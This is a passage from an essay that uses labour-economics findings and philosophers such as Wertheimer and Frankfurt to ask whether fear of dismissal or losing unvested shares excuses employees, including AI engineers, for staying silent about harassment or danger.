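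Dahl and Knepper suggest that employers coerce harassment victims into silence. This is a reasonable description because of the law, not because of their statistics. American law forbids employers to punish people for reporting harassment, so the threat of dismissal is wrongful, and it meets Wertheimer's test if the victim also has no reasonable alternative to silence. North Carolina made that threat more effective when it cut benefits, but the state had not threatened anyone. Similarly, unvested shares could still be an ordinary inducement even if they were found to double the time AI researchers stay in their jobs.

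An average effect is also weak evidence of why a particular person kept quiet. Surveys suggest that about 1 in 28 American workers experiences sexual harassment in a year, but only 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge. That is one charge for every 393 victims. Dahl and Knepper estimate that undoing North Carolina's cut to unemployment benefits would have increased charges by 39%, from 778 to 1,085. The same increase in the national rate would give 1.39 charges for every 393 victims. The cut would then explain the silence of only about one in a thousand victims who didn't file, although it had a large effect on the number of charges. The rest had other reasons, including other consequences of losing a job.

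The result would be very different if half of the engineers who knew about a danger already reported it. A 39% increase in reports would then mean that the pressure had silenced 39% of the others. We therefore need to know roughly how many engineers speak up when they have nothing to fear before we accept "I was afraid for my job" as the likely explanation of an engineer's silence. Someone who would have kept quiet anyway cannot use the pressure as an excuse, just as Frankfurt held that a threat does not excuse a person who had already decided to do what the threatener demanded.

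Evidence about behaviour is more relevant if we agree with Hawaii's commentators that the law should not condemn what most people would do. That standard depends on what most people do under pressure, but these studies mainly measure how much the pressure changes their conduct. If fear of deportation reduces complaints by 18%, 82 of every 100 people who would have complained still do. That counts against calling the fear irresistible, although those 82 may have had less to lose.

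Some employees may have an excuse for not refusing even if the average effect of these pressures is small. The green card process reduces job changes by about 20%, but this average may combine many people whom it hardly affected with a few who would have had to leave their families if they changed jobs. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an exit agreement shows that somebody could put most of his family's wealth at risk, but it doesn't justify blaming everyone who wouldn't.

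These studies also leave out the harm that complying would cause, so even a better measurement of the fear of dismissal would not show how much harm that fear can excuse.

A worker's behavior after the pressure ends is often better evidence about that worker than any average, though it isn't conclusive, since some people would have left then anyway. The figures from Gong and colleagues imply that between 47% and 71% of the option owners who resigned shortly after a vesting date had been waiting for it. The evidence can be stronger if the worker gave her reasons beforehand. An engineer might say that she is staying in work she believes is wrong only until a large award vests in March. If she resigns in April, we have good reason to believe her. If she is still there two years later, with no new award to wait for, the shares probably weren't what kept her.
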